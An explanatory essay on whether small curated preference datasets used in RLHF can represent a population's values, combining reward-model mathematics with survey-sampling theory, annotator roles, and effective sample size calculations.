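# Can a Small Curated Preference Dataset Represent a Population's Values?

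## Preference data, reward models and sample surveys

A preference dataset is a collection of human judgements about which of two or more answers to a prompt is best. AI developers use these judgements to train a reward model, which can score any answer, and then use the scores to train a chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces its origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning.

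The annotators who supply the judgements are far fewer than the people who will talk to the chatbot, just as the respondents to an opinion poll are far fewer than the population being studied. Statisticians have a well-developed theory of when a small sample can represent a whole population, and it matters most for small datasets. Some developers have had good results from small, heavily filtered sets of comparisons, but a chatbot can do well on a benchmark regardless of whose preferences it was trained on.

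In a hypothetical case, a woman tells a chatbot that her father has just died and asks for a few words of comfort. The two candidate replies are a secular one about memories and the friends around her, and a religious one that offers a prayer. Among the people whose values the dataset should represent (the target population), 70% prefer the secular reply and 30% the religious one. The developer can afford 10,000 comparisons, which have to cover this prompt and everything else people might ask.

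### From a comparison to a chatbot

Training usually has three phases, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes. First, the developer takes a language model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of good answers. Next, the developer uses this model to generate two answers to each of a set of prompts, asks annotators to pick the better one, and trains the reward model on their choices. Finally, the chatbot generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A prompt together with its candidate answers is called an item, and it is the counterpart of a survey question.

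Developers collect comparisons rather than marks out of ten or model answers because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, according to Lambert in *Preference Data*, the textbook's chapter on how developers collect judgements. Annotators often also grade the strength of their preference on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce the grade to a simple choice between the two answers before training. The chosen answer need not be good, since the annotator only has to prefer it to the other one.

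To get from choices to scores, most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and the logistic function σ turns the gap between them into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Since the probability depends only on the gap, adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change it.

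The reward model itself is typically a copy of the language model with one more layer on top, which outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to lower the average, over all comparisons in the dataset, of

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores both answers equally, the loss on that comparison is 0.69. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points higher, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores the rejected answer 2 points higher, the loss rises to 2.13.

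Suppose now that many annotators judge the bereavement item and 70% choose the secular reply. The average loss is lowest where σ(gap) = 0.70, which is a gap of log(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85. Widening the gap further would increase the loss on the 30% of comparisons that went the other way by more than it reduced the loss on the 70%, and narrowing it would also raise the average. The score gap therefore depends on the mix of annotators. If 85% of them preferred the secular reply, a correctly trained model would have a gap of 1.73.

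In the final phase, the algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and that the chatbot could otherwise end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. An answer's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the chatbot gives that answer and the probability the starting model gave it. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption and the form of the loss, so the mix of annotators still matters.

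Preference judgements can come from language models instead of people. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a large body of work that takes this approach, mainly because human annotators are expensive. Lambert puts a small contract with a data vendor at around $500,000, and notes that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Outsiders therefore mostly cannot check whose preferences a chatbot reflects.

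### What a random sample can establish

A survey starts with a target population and a question about it, such as what share prefers the secular reply. Researchers usually can't ask everyone, so they draw a sample from a sampling frame, the list or pool of people who can be selected. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. In a simple random sample, the most basic kind, that chance is the same for everyone.

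The sample share will differ from the true share because of variance and bias. Variance measures how much the results would scatter if the researcher repeated the survey many times with fresh samples. Bias is the difference between the average of those results and the true share. A survey of churchgoers on the bereavement item might have low variance but a large bias, giving nearly the same wrong answer every week.

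For a simple random sample, the scatter follows from a short calculation. One person's yes-or-no answer has variance p(1 − p), where p is the population share. Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n, and taking the square root returns it to the scale of percentages. Pollsters then multiply by 1.96 to get a range that will catch the true share in about 95 samples out of 100:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

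With 1,000 people and a share of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000) = 0.031, or about ±3 percentage points. The margin is largest at a 50% share and falls to ±2.8 points at 70%.

The formula does not include the size of the population. Each randomly chosen person has a 0.7 probability of answering "secular", whether the population is a hundred thousand or a hundred million. Size starts to matter only when the sample is a sizeable fraction of the population. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of 2.9 points in a town of 10,000 and 3.1 points in a large country. Statistics Canada's *3.5 Estimation* calls the effect minor for large populations. This helps small datasets, because a developer with a worldwide public needs no more randomly chosen annotators than one with a national public to estimate a single share equally well.

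The benefit of a bigger sample also shrinks quickly. Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many people. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American association of pollsters, notes that going from 1,000 people to 2,000 reduces the margin by only about one percentage point. Margins are larger for subgroups. In a poll of 1,000 people that includes 200 Hispanic respondents, the margin for that group is ±6.9 points. In the bereavement case, about 300 of 1,000 respondents would prefer the religious reply, and a follow-up question on what kind of religious comfort they want would have a margin of nearly ±6 points.

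AAPOR stresses that the margin of error applies only to probability samples, which annotation projects seldom use, and not to online panels that people join by choice. It also covers only the error that comes from random sampling. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* adds that weighting a sample to match the population widens the margin, an increase statisticians call the design effect.

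A huge sample can still be badly wrong. In 1936, the American magazine *Literary Digest* polled 10 million people about the presidential election and got roughly 2.4 million replies. If those replies had been a simple random sample, the margin of error would have been under a tenth of a percentage point. The magazine predicted a decisive win for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt took 62% of the vote. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, blame the error partly on a sampling frame built from magazine readers, telephone lists and club memberships, which missed poorer voters. The larger cause, they say, was that people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more likely to mail back their answers.

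### Annotation as a kind of survey

Survey researchers keep track of these failures with a framework called total survey error. It sorts them into errors of representation (are these the right people?) and errors of measurement (do their answers capture what they think?). Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, argued that labelling data for AI is close enough to answering a web survey for the same thinking to apply, and Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for pollsters, matched the framework to annotation part by part. Applied to preference data, with the annotator as respondent and the item as question, the match looks like this:

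| Source of error | In a survey | In a preference dataset | In the bereavement case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The frame misses part of the population | The vendor has no annotators from some groups | Hardly any devout people work for the vendor |
| Sampling | Chance makes the sample differ from the frame | Chance makes the hired annotators differ from the pool | Of 100 annotators, 38 prefer the religious reply instead of 30 |
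| Nonresponse | Selected people refuse, or skip questions | Annotators turn down the work, or skip items | Recently bereaved annotators skip the item |
| Measurement | The answer differs from the respondent's view | The choice differs from the annotator's preference | An annotator picks the longer reply without finishing either |
| Choice of items | The questionnaire leaves out part of the topic | The prompts or answers leave out some value conflicts | No prompt in the set mentions grief |

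Sampling error is the only error in the table that reliably shrinks as the number of annotators grows. Adding annotators from the same source mostly repeats the other errors. Coverage and nonresponse distort the results when the traits that keep people out of the data also affect their judgements, which Eckman and colleagues call selection bias.

Even a comparison that seems simple is subject to measurement error. To answer a question, a person has to understand it, recall relevant information, form a judgement, and fit that judgement to the options offered. People take shortcuts at every step. Opinions are especially easy to sway because many people have none ready and form one on the spot from whatever the screen suggests. The 2026 course material by Eckman and colleagues reports an experiment with five layouts of the same labelling task. The share of posts that annotators marked as offensive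 ranged from 52% to 59% depending on the layout, a spread more than twice the margin of error of a 1,000-person poll.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, go further and argue that some recorded preferences are not preferences at all. When they removed the annotators with the most inconsistent answers from two RLHF datasets, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. That is a large effect for a step many developers would regard as routine data cleaning, but it does not by itself show which verdict was closer to what people think.

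Calling something a measurement error assumes that there is a true value, which traditionally belongs to the respondent in surveys and to the item in annotation. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) writes a survey answer as Y = μᵢ + error, where μᵢ is the true value for respondent i, such as how many hours of television that person actually watched. In ordinary labelling, the true value is μⱼ for item j, such as whether a photograph shows a bicycle. An annotator who keeps giving the wrong answer has a personal bias, which is one of the components into which the paper divides the error.

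Under the labelling version, if the bereavement item has one true answer and the majority determines it, an annotator who always prefers religious comfort counts as a source of systematic error, and a careful developer would correct for her or drop her. Chew and colleagues therefore extend the model so that the true label can differ between annotators, and they offer a test of whether a task behaves as if it had one shared truth or many personal ones. For questions of value, the survey version is surely the better starting point, because it treats the annotator's choice as a correct measurement of her own view, which is part of what the dataset should represent.

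Eckman and colleagues state explicitly that the analogy with surveys has a limit. A survey is complete once it produces a good estimate of a proportion, such as the share of adults without health insurance. Training data must allow a model to learn a pattern that applies to cases nobody has labelled. They consider it more important for the labels to reflect the population's views across all the items together than on each single item.

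Survey researchers and machine-learning engineers use the word "representative" differently. Survey researchers want groups in their true proportions. According to the 2026 course material, machine-learning engineers often oversample the rare group until both are equally common, because a model then learns the boundary between them better. Balancing the bereavement item this way, with as many religious choices as secular ones, reduces the Bradley–Terry gap from 0.85 to zero. The reward model is trained on many examples of both preferences but no longer reflects that one is more than twice as common as the other.

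The two aims also require spending the budget differently. The developer could put the bereavement item to 10,000 randomly chosen people and learn the secular share to within 0.9 of a point, but that would leave no budget for questions about divorce, euthanasia or how to discipline a child. Annotation projects typically collect about three judgements on each of thousands of items. Three judgements are too few to measure opinion on any one item. If 70% of the population prefers the secular reply and 30% the religious one, the religious reply will still win the majority of three about 22% of the time by chance. But 3,300 such items can expose the reward model to the same division of opinion in many settings, provided that enough of them touch on it and that the people judging them are divided in the way the population is.

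## What it means for a dataset to represent a population

A developer might want annotators to serve as assistants, informants or a jury, and each role calls for a different group of people. Whether the annotators should be divided in the same way as the population therefore depends on why the developer is asking them.

### Three roles for annotators

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles and argues that developers rarely make clear which one they have in mind.

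In the role Coyne calls extension, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. His main example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2022 to follow instructions. Its developers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences as researchers, and they marked down applicants for annotation work who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If the designers of such a project favour the secular reply to the bereaved woman, a devout annotator who picks the prayer has made a mistake under extension.

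Annotators can also supply evidence, which means telling the designers something they don't know. The evidence may be a fact, such as whether a drug dose is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find an expression offensive. Coyne places Anthropic's early RLHF work in this category because its annotators could interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and were not selected for agreement.

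The remaining role is authority. Here the annotators decide how the chatbot should behave, and the developer has a reason to comply even when it thinks they are wrong. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", whose decisions count because of who made them. He derives different rules for running a project from each role:

| Role | Whom to select | How to check the judgements | How to combine them |
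|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Against the designers' own answers, or by agreement among annotators | Usually one verdict per item; disagreement is noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | By agreement among annotators | Usually one verdict per item |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative pool, or people who know the community's views well | Neither by agreement nor against the designers' answers | As shares, such as 70% and 30% |
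| Authority | A random, representative group | Neither by agreement nor against the designers' answers | By whatever rule is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Developers can easily get quality checks wrong. Agreement among annotators is a standard measure of quality, and it makes sense for questions about drug doses. But if a developer wants to know a community's views, dropping the annotators who often disagree with the rest discards what the project was meant to measure, which Coyne calls self-defeat. If the developer then advertises the result as the public's verdict, it also appears to have handed the public a responsibility that it still holds.

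Random selection has no particular value for extension, where a dozen well-trained people would do better than a thousand strangers. Nor does it help much with facts, since a few pharmacists know more about doses than a cross-section of the public. It matters for evidence about a community's views because the step from a thousand annotators to millions of other people relies on the two differing only by chance. Authority depends on it even more heavily. The public did not elect the annotators or agree to be bound by them, so in Coyne's view their only claim to authority is that they are a random and representative group. (The developer, he adds, probably also has to consent.)

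These two reasons for random selection are separate. If 30% of the population prefers the religious reply but 38 of 100 randomly selected annotators do, the estimate is eight points too high, but the procedure was still fair. A statistician might reweight a panel of volunteers and estimate the share correctly, but it would still be unclear why those volunteers should decide for everyone else. Coyne's case for authority draws on philosophers who want to choose legislators by lot, and a reader who rejects their view can still accept random selection as a way of finding out what people think.

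### What "representative" can mean

In 1979 and 1980 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers on how writers use the phrase "representative sample". Ochsner (2021), in *Representativeness of Surveys and its Analysis*, a guide for survey researchers, reports that they found nine meanings, and more confusion in the statistical literature than in newspapers. Five of the meanings were in general use:

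- a bare assurance that the data are good
- the absence of forces that select some people over others
- a miniature of the population
- a set of typical cases
- coverage of the population's different parts

In the other four, "representative" is a loose term for a sampling method that the writer then specifies. Kruskal and Mosteller would keep the phrase only for this use, and only for probability samples.

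Most people probably imagine the miniature, but it is unattainable. Ochsner repeats a calculation that cross-classifies people by sex, marital status, family size, region, type of city, occupation, education and income. Even with only a few categories for each, there are 57,600 combinations. The developer's 10,000 comparisons could not supply one judgement for each combination, and the list omits religion, which matters most in the bereavement case.

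Coverage is less demanding. It requires at least one member of each relevant group, in any proportion. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, liken it to Noah's Ark. They found both ideas, miniature and coverage, in papers that introduced new machine-learning datasets, and argue that the contrast between them is especially important for AI. One devout and one secular annotator would satisfy coverage on the bereavement item, but their even split would hide the 70/30 division, just as a balanced training set does. Preference data needs value coverage as well as the right people. Value coverage is the extent to which the population's differences in values appear in the data and can be learned from it. A devout annotator who judges only computer code adds nothing to value coverage.

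*Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) recounts that in 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman doubted that anyone could define a representative sample in general, and defined a representative method instead. A sample can be badly out of proportion and still come from a sound method, because a researcher who knows each person's chance of selection can correct the imbalance with weights. On this view, nobody can tell whether a preference dataset is representative without knowing how its annotators were selected.

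Whether a dataset represents a population also depends on what the data are for. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, splits the error of a sample average into data quality, data quantity and the difficulty of the problem, and notes that a dataset can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another. Ochsner describes representation as a property of the particular estimate, so the same data can be biased for one research question and sound for the next.

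### Four things a dataset might recover

A developer might want to know any of four things about a population's preferences on a single item. The average preference is the mean strength of feeling, with one answer counted as positive and the other as negative. The majority choice is the answer that more than half of people pick. The full distribution is the share of people who pick each answer, ideally with how strongly they feel and how their choices on different items are correlated. The fourth is the preference of each subgroup.

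To see how these differ, suppose that 20% of the target population is devout. Of the devout, 90% prefer the religious reply, compared with 15% of everyone else, which again gives 30% overall. Suppose also that people who prefer the secular reply prefer it mildly, by 1 point on a scale of strength, while those who prefer the religious reply prefer it by 3 points. A developer collects judgements from a large pool of annotators that contains no devout people but is otherwise a perfect cross-section of the population.

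| Quantity | Target population | Dataset without devout annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Average preference | 0.2 points towards the religious reply | 0.4 points towards the secular reply |
| Majority choice | Secular | Secular |
| Full distribution | 70% secular, 30% religious | 85% secular, 15% religious |
| Preference of the devout | 90% religious | No data |

The dataset gives the right majority choice, and it is useless for learning what the devout want. The average preference even points the wrong way, because the missing people were mostly those who felt strongly. (Averaging also assumes that one person's 3 points mean the same as another's, which is itself contested.)

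Even with a perfect random sample, a developer can lose the same information by storing too little of the data. A file that contains only the winning answer to each item omits the distribution of votes. Votes stored without a record of who cast them can't be broken down by subgroup. Reducing graded preferences to a simple choice also removes strength of feeling.

Which quantity matters depends on the product and the role of the annotators. Majority choice might be enough for a chatbot that must give everyone the same reply, particularly if the annotators hold authority and majority rule is fair. Coyne points out that majority rule is easier to accept when there are many votes and people who lose one can win others. The 30% who lose on the bereavement item might be different people from those who lose on divorce or euthanasia, or the same people every time. The majority choices would be identical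 in both cases, so only a dataset that links each annotator's judgements across items can show whether the same people always lose.

### Do choices express values?

All four quantities are built from choices between answers. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), one of several recent works that reject treating such choices as a record of values, traces the practice to revealed preference theory in economics.

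Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case against it in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that a preference ranks two options but leaves out the reasons. People construct their preferences from richer concepts such as honesty, helpfulness or health, and a developer who doesn't know which of these shaped a choice cannot predict what the same person would want in a new situation. Two annotators might both choose the secular reply, one because she thinks prayer is pointless and the other because she thinks it presumptuous to offer prayer to a stranger whose beliefs she doesn't know. If the grieving woman had mentioned her church, they would probably have disagreed.

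Some choices may not reflect any preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. The options may be good and bad in such different ways that neither is better, yet they are not equal. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that choices cannot reveal values in such cases, because a record that someone picked Lisbon over Barcelona does not show whether they found the choice hard. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single score, so it can only treat one answer as better or the two as equal. If torn annotators pick at random, about half will choose each answer, and the reward model will learn to score the two about equally, just as it would for a population split evenly between two firmly held views.

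The wording of the question matters too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a developer asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories. Most say yes, but some of the same people might say no if asked whether such a chatbot should exist, all things considered. Once the choices are in the dataset, they all look alike. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects that current training methods don't distinguish deep moral commitments from surface-level preferences, although people's values and preferences form a hierarchy.

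Zhi-Xuan and colleagues supply much of the reply themselves. They argue that people construct preferences from their values, so preferences carry information about those values and can serve as proxies as long as nobody mistakes them for the goal. They also accept that a single score can work in narrow settings such as travel planning or maths homework, where people readily trade one consideration against another. They add that annotators in RLHF usually judge how well an answer meets a standard such as harmlessness, rather than what they would like for themselves.

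This reply seems good enough for preference data in general, but it helps little when a dataset has only a few items. We can infer little about an annotator's values from one choice, but much more from a pattern of choices if the items differ in the right ways, for example if one grieving user mentions her church, another mentions her atheism and a third doesn't mention religion. Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether an annotator takes consistent positions on different items that involve the same value. They acknowledge that this check can't detect when two annotators understand "harmful" differently, because both will pass if each sticks to her own reading.

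### Two attempts to consult a public

Two AI companies have asked about a thousand people to help decide how a chatbot should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran Collective Constitutional AI. They recruited about 1,000 American adults, aiming to match the country on age, gender, income and geography. Participants voted on general principles for a chatbot on an online platform, rather than comparing answers, and could propose their own principles. Anthropic turned the principles with broad support across opinion groups into a "constitution", a list that a language model applies when it judges answers during training. The company then trained one model on this list and another on a list it had written itself. The two lists shared roughly half of their concepts and values.

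Coyne reads the exercise as a mixture of authority and evidence, in which the AI extends the judgement of a representative body instead of its designers' judgement. Asking people for principles also avoids guessing the values behind their choices. The drawback is that general principles are easy to agree on. Both sides in the bereavement case could vote for a chatbot that is compassionate and respects people's beliefs, and still disagree about the prayer.

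For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts whose ideal answer might be a matter of opinion. For each prompt, they ranked four candidate answers and explained their ranking. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed with it mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

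Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, then adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence while the company kept the authority. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a public feedback mechanism in which the company is investing.

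The OpenAI group has obvious gaps as a sample of the world's views. Participants had to be able to read English, which OpenAI lists as a source of selection bias. The 18 countries other than the United States averaged about 37 participants each, so even a random sample would have had a margin of error of about 16 percentage points for a typical country, and more on any single prompt. The 80% figure is also an average, so it could mean that everyone agreed with the Model Spec on four judgements out of five, or that a fifth of the participants disagreed with it throughout.

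Both projects looked mainly for common ground. Anthropic kept the principles that had support across groups, and OpenAI says it focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research. A thousand people may well be enough to find common ground, but learning how a population is divided and what its subgroups want is considerably harder.

### The argument for "yes"

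The argument that a small curated preference dataset can do this harder job has five premises. Each concerns a different stage between the population and the chatbot, and a difference in values that is lost at one stage will usually be missing from all later stages.

1. A few hundred or a few thousand people are enough to estimate the population's preferences, and those of its main subgroups, with useful precision.
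2. The people who supply judgements differ from the rest of the target population only by chance, or in ways that the developer can correct.
3. The items shown to them cover the matters on which the population disagrees.
4. Curation removes noise, such as careless or mistaken judgements, and leaves differences in values in place.
5. The reward model keeps the differences that the sample contains.

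## How many people, and how many judgements from each

The first premise is that a few hundred or a few thousand people are enough. Developers normally report the size of a preference dataset as a number of comparisons, but 10,000 comparisons could come from 40 people or from 10,000. A dataset can easily have enough comparisons to train a reward model but far too few people to represent a population.

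### Comparisons needed to fit a reward model

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out how quickly a Bradley–Terry reward model improves with more data. They assume a linear model. A pretrained language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of d numbers, called features, and the score is a weighted sum of them:

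r(answer) = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ_dφ_d

The features φ stay fixed, and training chooses only the weights θ. This amounts to removing the last layer of a language model and training a new one, although in practice developers often adjust the features as well. Zhu and colleagues also assume that every choice in the data comes from one true set of weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted model then satisfies

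typical error in score gaps ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

where n is the number of comparisons and C is a constant. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between the estimated and true score gaps, taken over the pairs of answers in the dataset. Apart from the δ term, which is usually small, the error shrinks as √(d/n). Halving it takes four times as many comparisons, as with a poll's margin of error.

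Pretraining helps by keeping d small. If a language model produces 4,096 features, a common number for a mid-sized model, √(d/n) is 0.64 with 10,000 comparisons. But Zhu and colleagues point out that the features of meaningful prompts and answers usually vary in far fewer directions than their number suggests. If 50 directions were enough, √(d/n) would be 0.07, and a developer who had to learn all 4,096 would need about 820,000 comparisons to match that. (C is unknown, so these figures can be used to compare datasets but not to calculate the error itself.) A few thousand comparisons can achieve a lot because the language model can already distinguish a religious reply from a secular one, and the comparisons only have to establish how much that difference should count.

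The bound covers only the kinds of difference that appear in the data. If no pair in the dataset compares a prayer with a secular reply, the error in the weight for religious content can be any size. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which a chatbot that always gives the top-scoring answer does worse than the best possible chatbot by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the developer collects. Lowering the scores of answers that are rare in the data solves the problem.

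Developers can also learn more from each comparison. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model on how strongly people prefer an answer, which it infers from signals such as how quickly they choose. On synthetic data with simulated response times, it needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

This theory does not take the number of annotators into account. One person who made all 10,000 comparisons would fit the assumption of a single true set of weights better than any crowd. With 40 annotators, extra comparisons bring the reward model closer to the scores that best fit those 40 people's choices, but those scores may differ considerably from the ones that best fit the population's choices.

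### People needed to represent a population

Suppose the developer spends all 10,000 comparisons on variants of the bereavement item, each with a secular and a religious reply, to find out how often the population chooses the secular one. If each judgement came from a different randomly chosen person, the margin of error would be ±0.9 percentage points. But an annotator who picks the religious reply once will probably pick it again, so her second judgement adds less information than a judgement from someone new.

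The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much less. It is 0 if two judgements by the same annotator are no more alike than judgements by different annotators, and 1 if each annotator always makes the same choice. Let J randomly chosen people make m judgements each, and let σ² be the variance of a single judgement. The variance of one person's average is the sum of m variances, each σ², and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρσ², all divided by m²:

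variance of one person's average = σ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

Averaging over J independent people divides this by J. A simple random sample of Jm people with one judgement each would have variance σ²/(Jm). The ratio of the two is the design effect, and dividing the number of judgements by it gives the effective sample size:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = Jm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

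This effective sample size reflects variance only and leaves out bias. For 10,000 comparisons it works out as follows:

| Annotators | Judgements each | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 250 | 1,672 | 386 | 132 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 8,475 | 5,263 | 2,703 |
| 2,500 | 4 | 9,434 | 7,692 | 5,263 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

At ρ = 0.1, 10,000 comparisons by 40 annotators give about as much information as single judgements from 386 people, and the margin of error on a 70% share is ±4.6 points. Spreading the same number of comparisons across 1,000 annotators reduces the margin to ±1.2 points. Using 2,500 annotators reduces it by only another 0.2 points.

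As m grows, the effective sample size approaches a ceiling of J/ρ, so J people can provide the equivalent of at most J/ρ independent judgements, however many comparisons each makes. For 40 people at ρ = 0.1, the ceiling is 400. If the developer doubled the budget and had the same 40 people make another 10,000 comparisons, the effective sample size would rise from 386 to 393.

Results that settle as judgements are added do not show that a dataset includes enough people. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, collected 800 judgements from 80 people on whether each of 50 questions called for a subjective answer. Random subsets of 100, 300 and 600 judgements gave results increasingly close to those of the full set, and Kraus and Kroll concluded that the full set showed what a survey of all their users would find. But larger subsets of any dataset converge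 on that dataset, whoever its annotators are. Their rule of thumb, that a task needs a larger sample the more disagreement the researcher expects, is sound, but for questions of value the sample should grow by adding people, not by collecting more judgements from each person.

The table assumes that every annotator makes the same number of judgements. If they don't, m in the design effect becomes the sum of the annotators' squared judgement counts divided by the total number of judgements. Suppose 100 of 1,000 annotators make half of the judgements, 50 each, and the other 900 share the rest equally. At ρ = 0.1 the effective sample size falls from 5,263 to about 2,700, and each prolific annotator counts nine times as much as each of the others.

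If new annotators cost nothing to recruit, one judgement from each would always be best. In practice, developers have to find, screen and train them. If adding a person costs c times as much as one more judgement, the most accurate use of a fixed budget is

judgements per person = √(c × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

With c = 20, this comes to 31 judgements per person at ρ = 0.02, 13 at ρ = 0.1 and 7 at ρ = 0.3. Even with fairly high recruitment costs, 250 judgements per person on the same conflict of values is far too many.

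### How alike one person's judgements are

The intraclass correlation, ρ, depends on the items. It should be close to zero for questions about whether computer code runs, since careful annotators will mostly agree and their mistakes will have little to do with their values. It would be high for the bereavement item. In the version where 20% of the population is devout, the devout choose the religious reply 90% of the time and everyone else chooses it 15% of the time. The variance between people is then at least 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.90 − 0.15)² = 0.09, and the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so ρ is at least 0.43. At that value, the 40 annotators' judgements are equivalent to 93 independent ones and have a margin of error of ±9.3 points, compared with ±2.0 points for a thousand annotators.

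*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) provides one of the few measurements from real preference data from which ρ can be estimated. Seven students read 60 pairs of short stories, one by a model trained to reason and one by a model without that training, and chose the better story in each pair. Across separate analyses for each pair of models and each quality, such as empathy or engagement, the median variance on the log-odds scale was 0.38 between annotators and 0.28 between story pairs. A logistic model also assigns a variance of 3.29 to each choice, so annotators account for 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.28 + 3.29) of the total variance, or about 0.1.

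That happens to match the middle column of the table, but seven people from two university departments are too few to estimate ρ precisely. The students' overall preferences differed widely, with one choosing the reasoning model's story 37% of the time and another 80%. Taste in fiction might also divide people either less or more than religion does.

The ρ in the design effect is easy to confuse with another intraclass correlation, which measures how far different people agree about the same answer. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) measured this agreement by asking people to rate chatbot answers from 1 to 100. For written answers, the correlation was 0.24 for a single rating. When this correlation is high, each judgement is a better guide to what other people think, whereas a high ρ in the design effect makes each extra judgement from the same person less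 useful. Broukhim and colleagues note that researchers rarely compute intraclass correlations of any kind for preference data.

Ignoring who made the judgements can be misleading. In a model evaluation in *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators each rated the output of eight systems on 290 items, which gave 6,960 ratings. A standard test that treated the ratings as independent gave very strong evidence that some systems were better than others (F = 18.6, p < 10⁻¹⁶). When the test treated the three annotators as a sample from a wider population, it gave no evidence of a difference (F = 0.59, p = 0.76). The annotators preferred different systems, and the ratings could not establish which annotator was typical of that population.

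### Annotator numbers in existing datasets

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with about 40 contractors. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) report in *MixDPO* that about 115 people annotated HH, the data on helpfulness and harmlessness that Anthropic released in 2022. Later projects have recruited many more people. MultiPref, which collects several judgements on each comparison, had 227 annotators. Imai and colleagues report over 1,500 participants in PRISM, who rated answers from their own conversations with chatbots, and 3,196 in Community Alignment, which covers several languages and cultures.

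The table applies the ceiling J/ρ to these numbers. Its last column gives the chance that a random sample of this size would include nobody from a group making up 2% of the population.

| Dataset | Annotators | Ceiling at ρ = 0.1 | Ceiling at ρ = 0.3 | Chance of missing a 2% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | about 40 | 400 | 133 | 45% |
| Anthropic HH | about 115 | 1,150 | 383 | 10% |
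| MultiPref | 227 | 2,270 | 757 | 1% |
| PRISM | over 1,500 | 15,000 | 5,000 | under 0.1% |
| Community Alignment | 3,196 | 31,960 | 10,653 | under 0.1% |

These are best cases, because they assume random selection and equal workloads and ignore variation between prompts. The ceiling hardly matters for InstructGPT, since OpenAI did not set out to measure public opinion. Nobody outside Anthropic can work out ρ for HH, because the released data do not record which annotator made which judgement.

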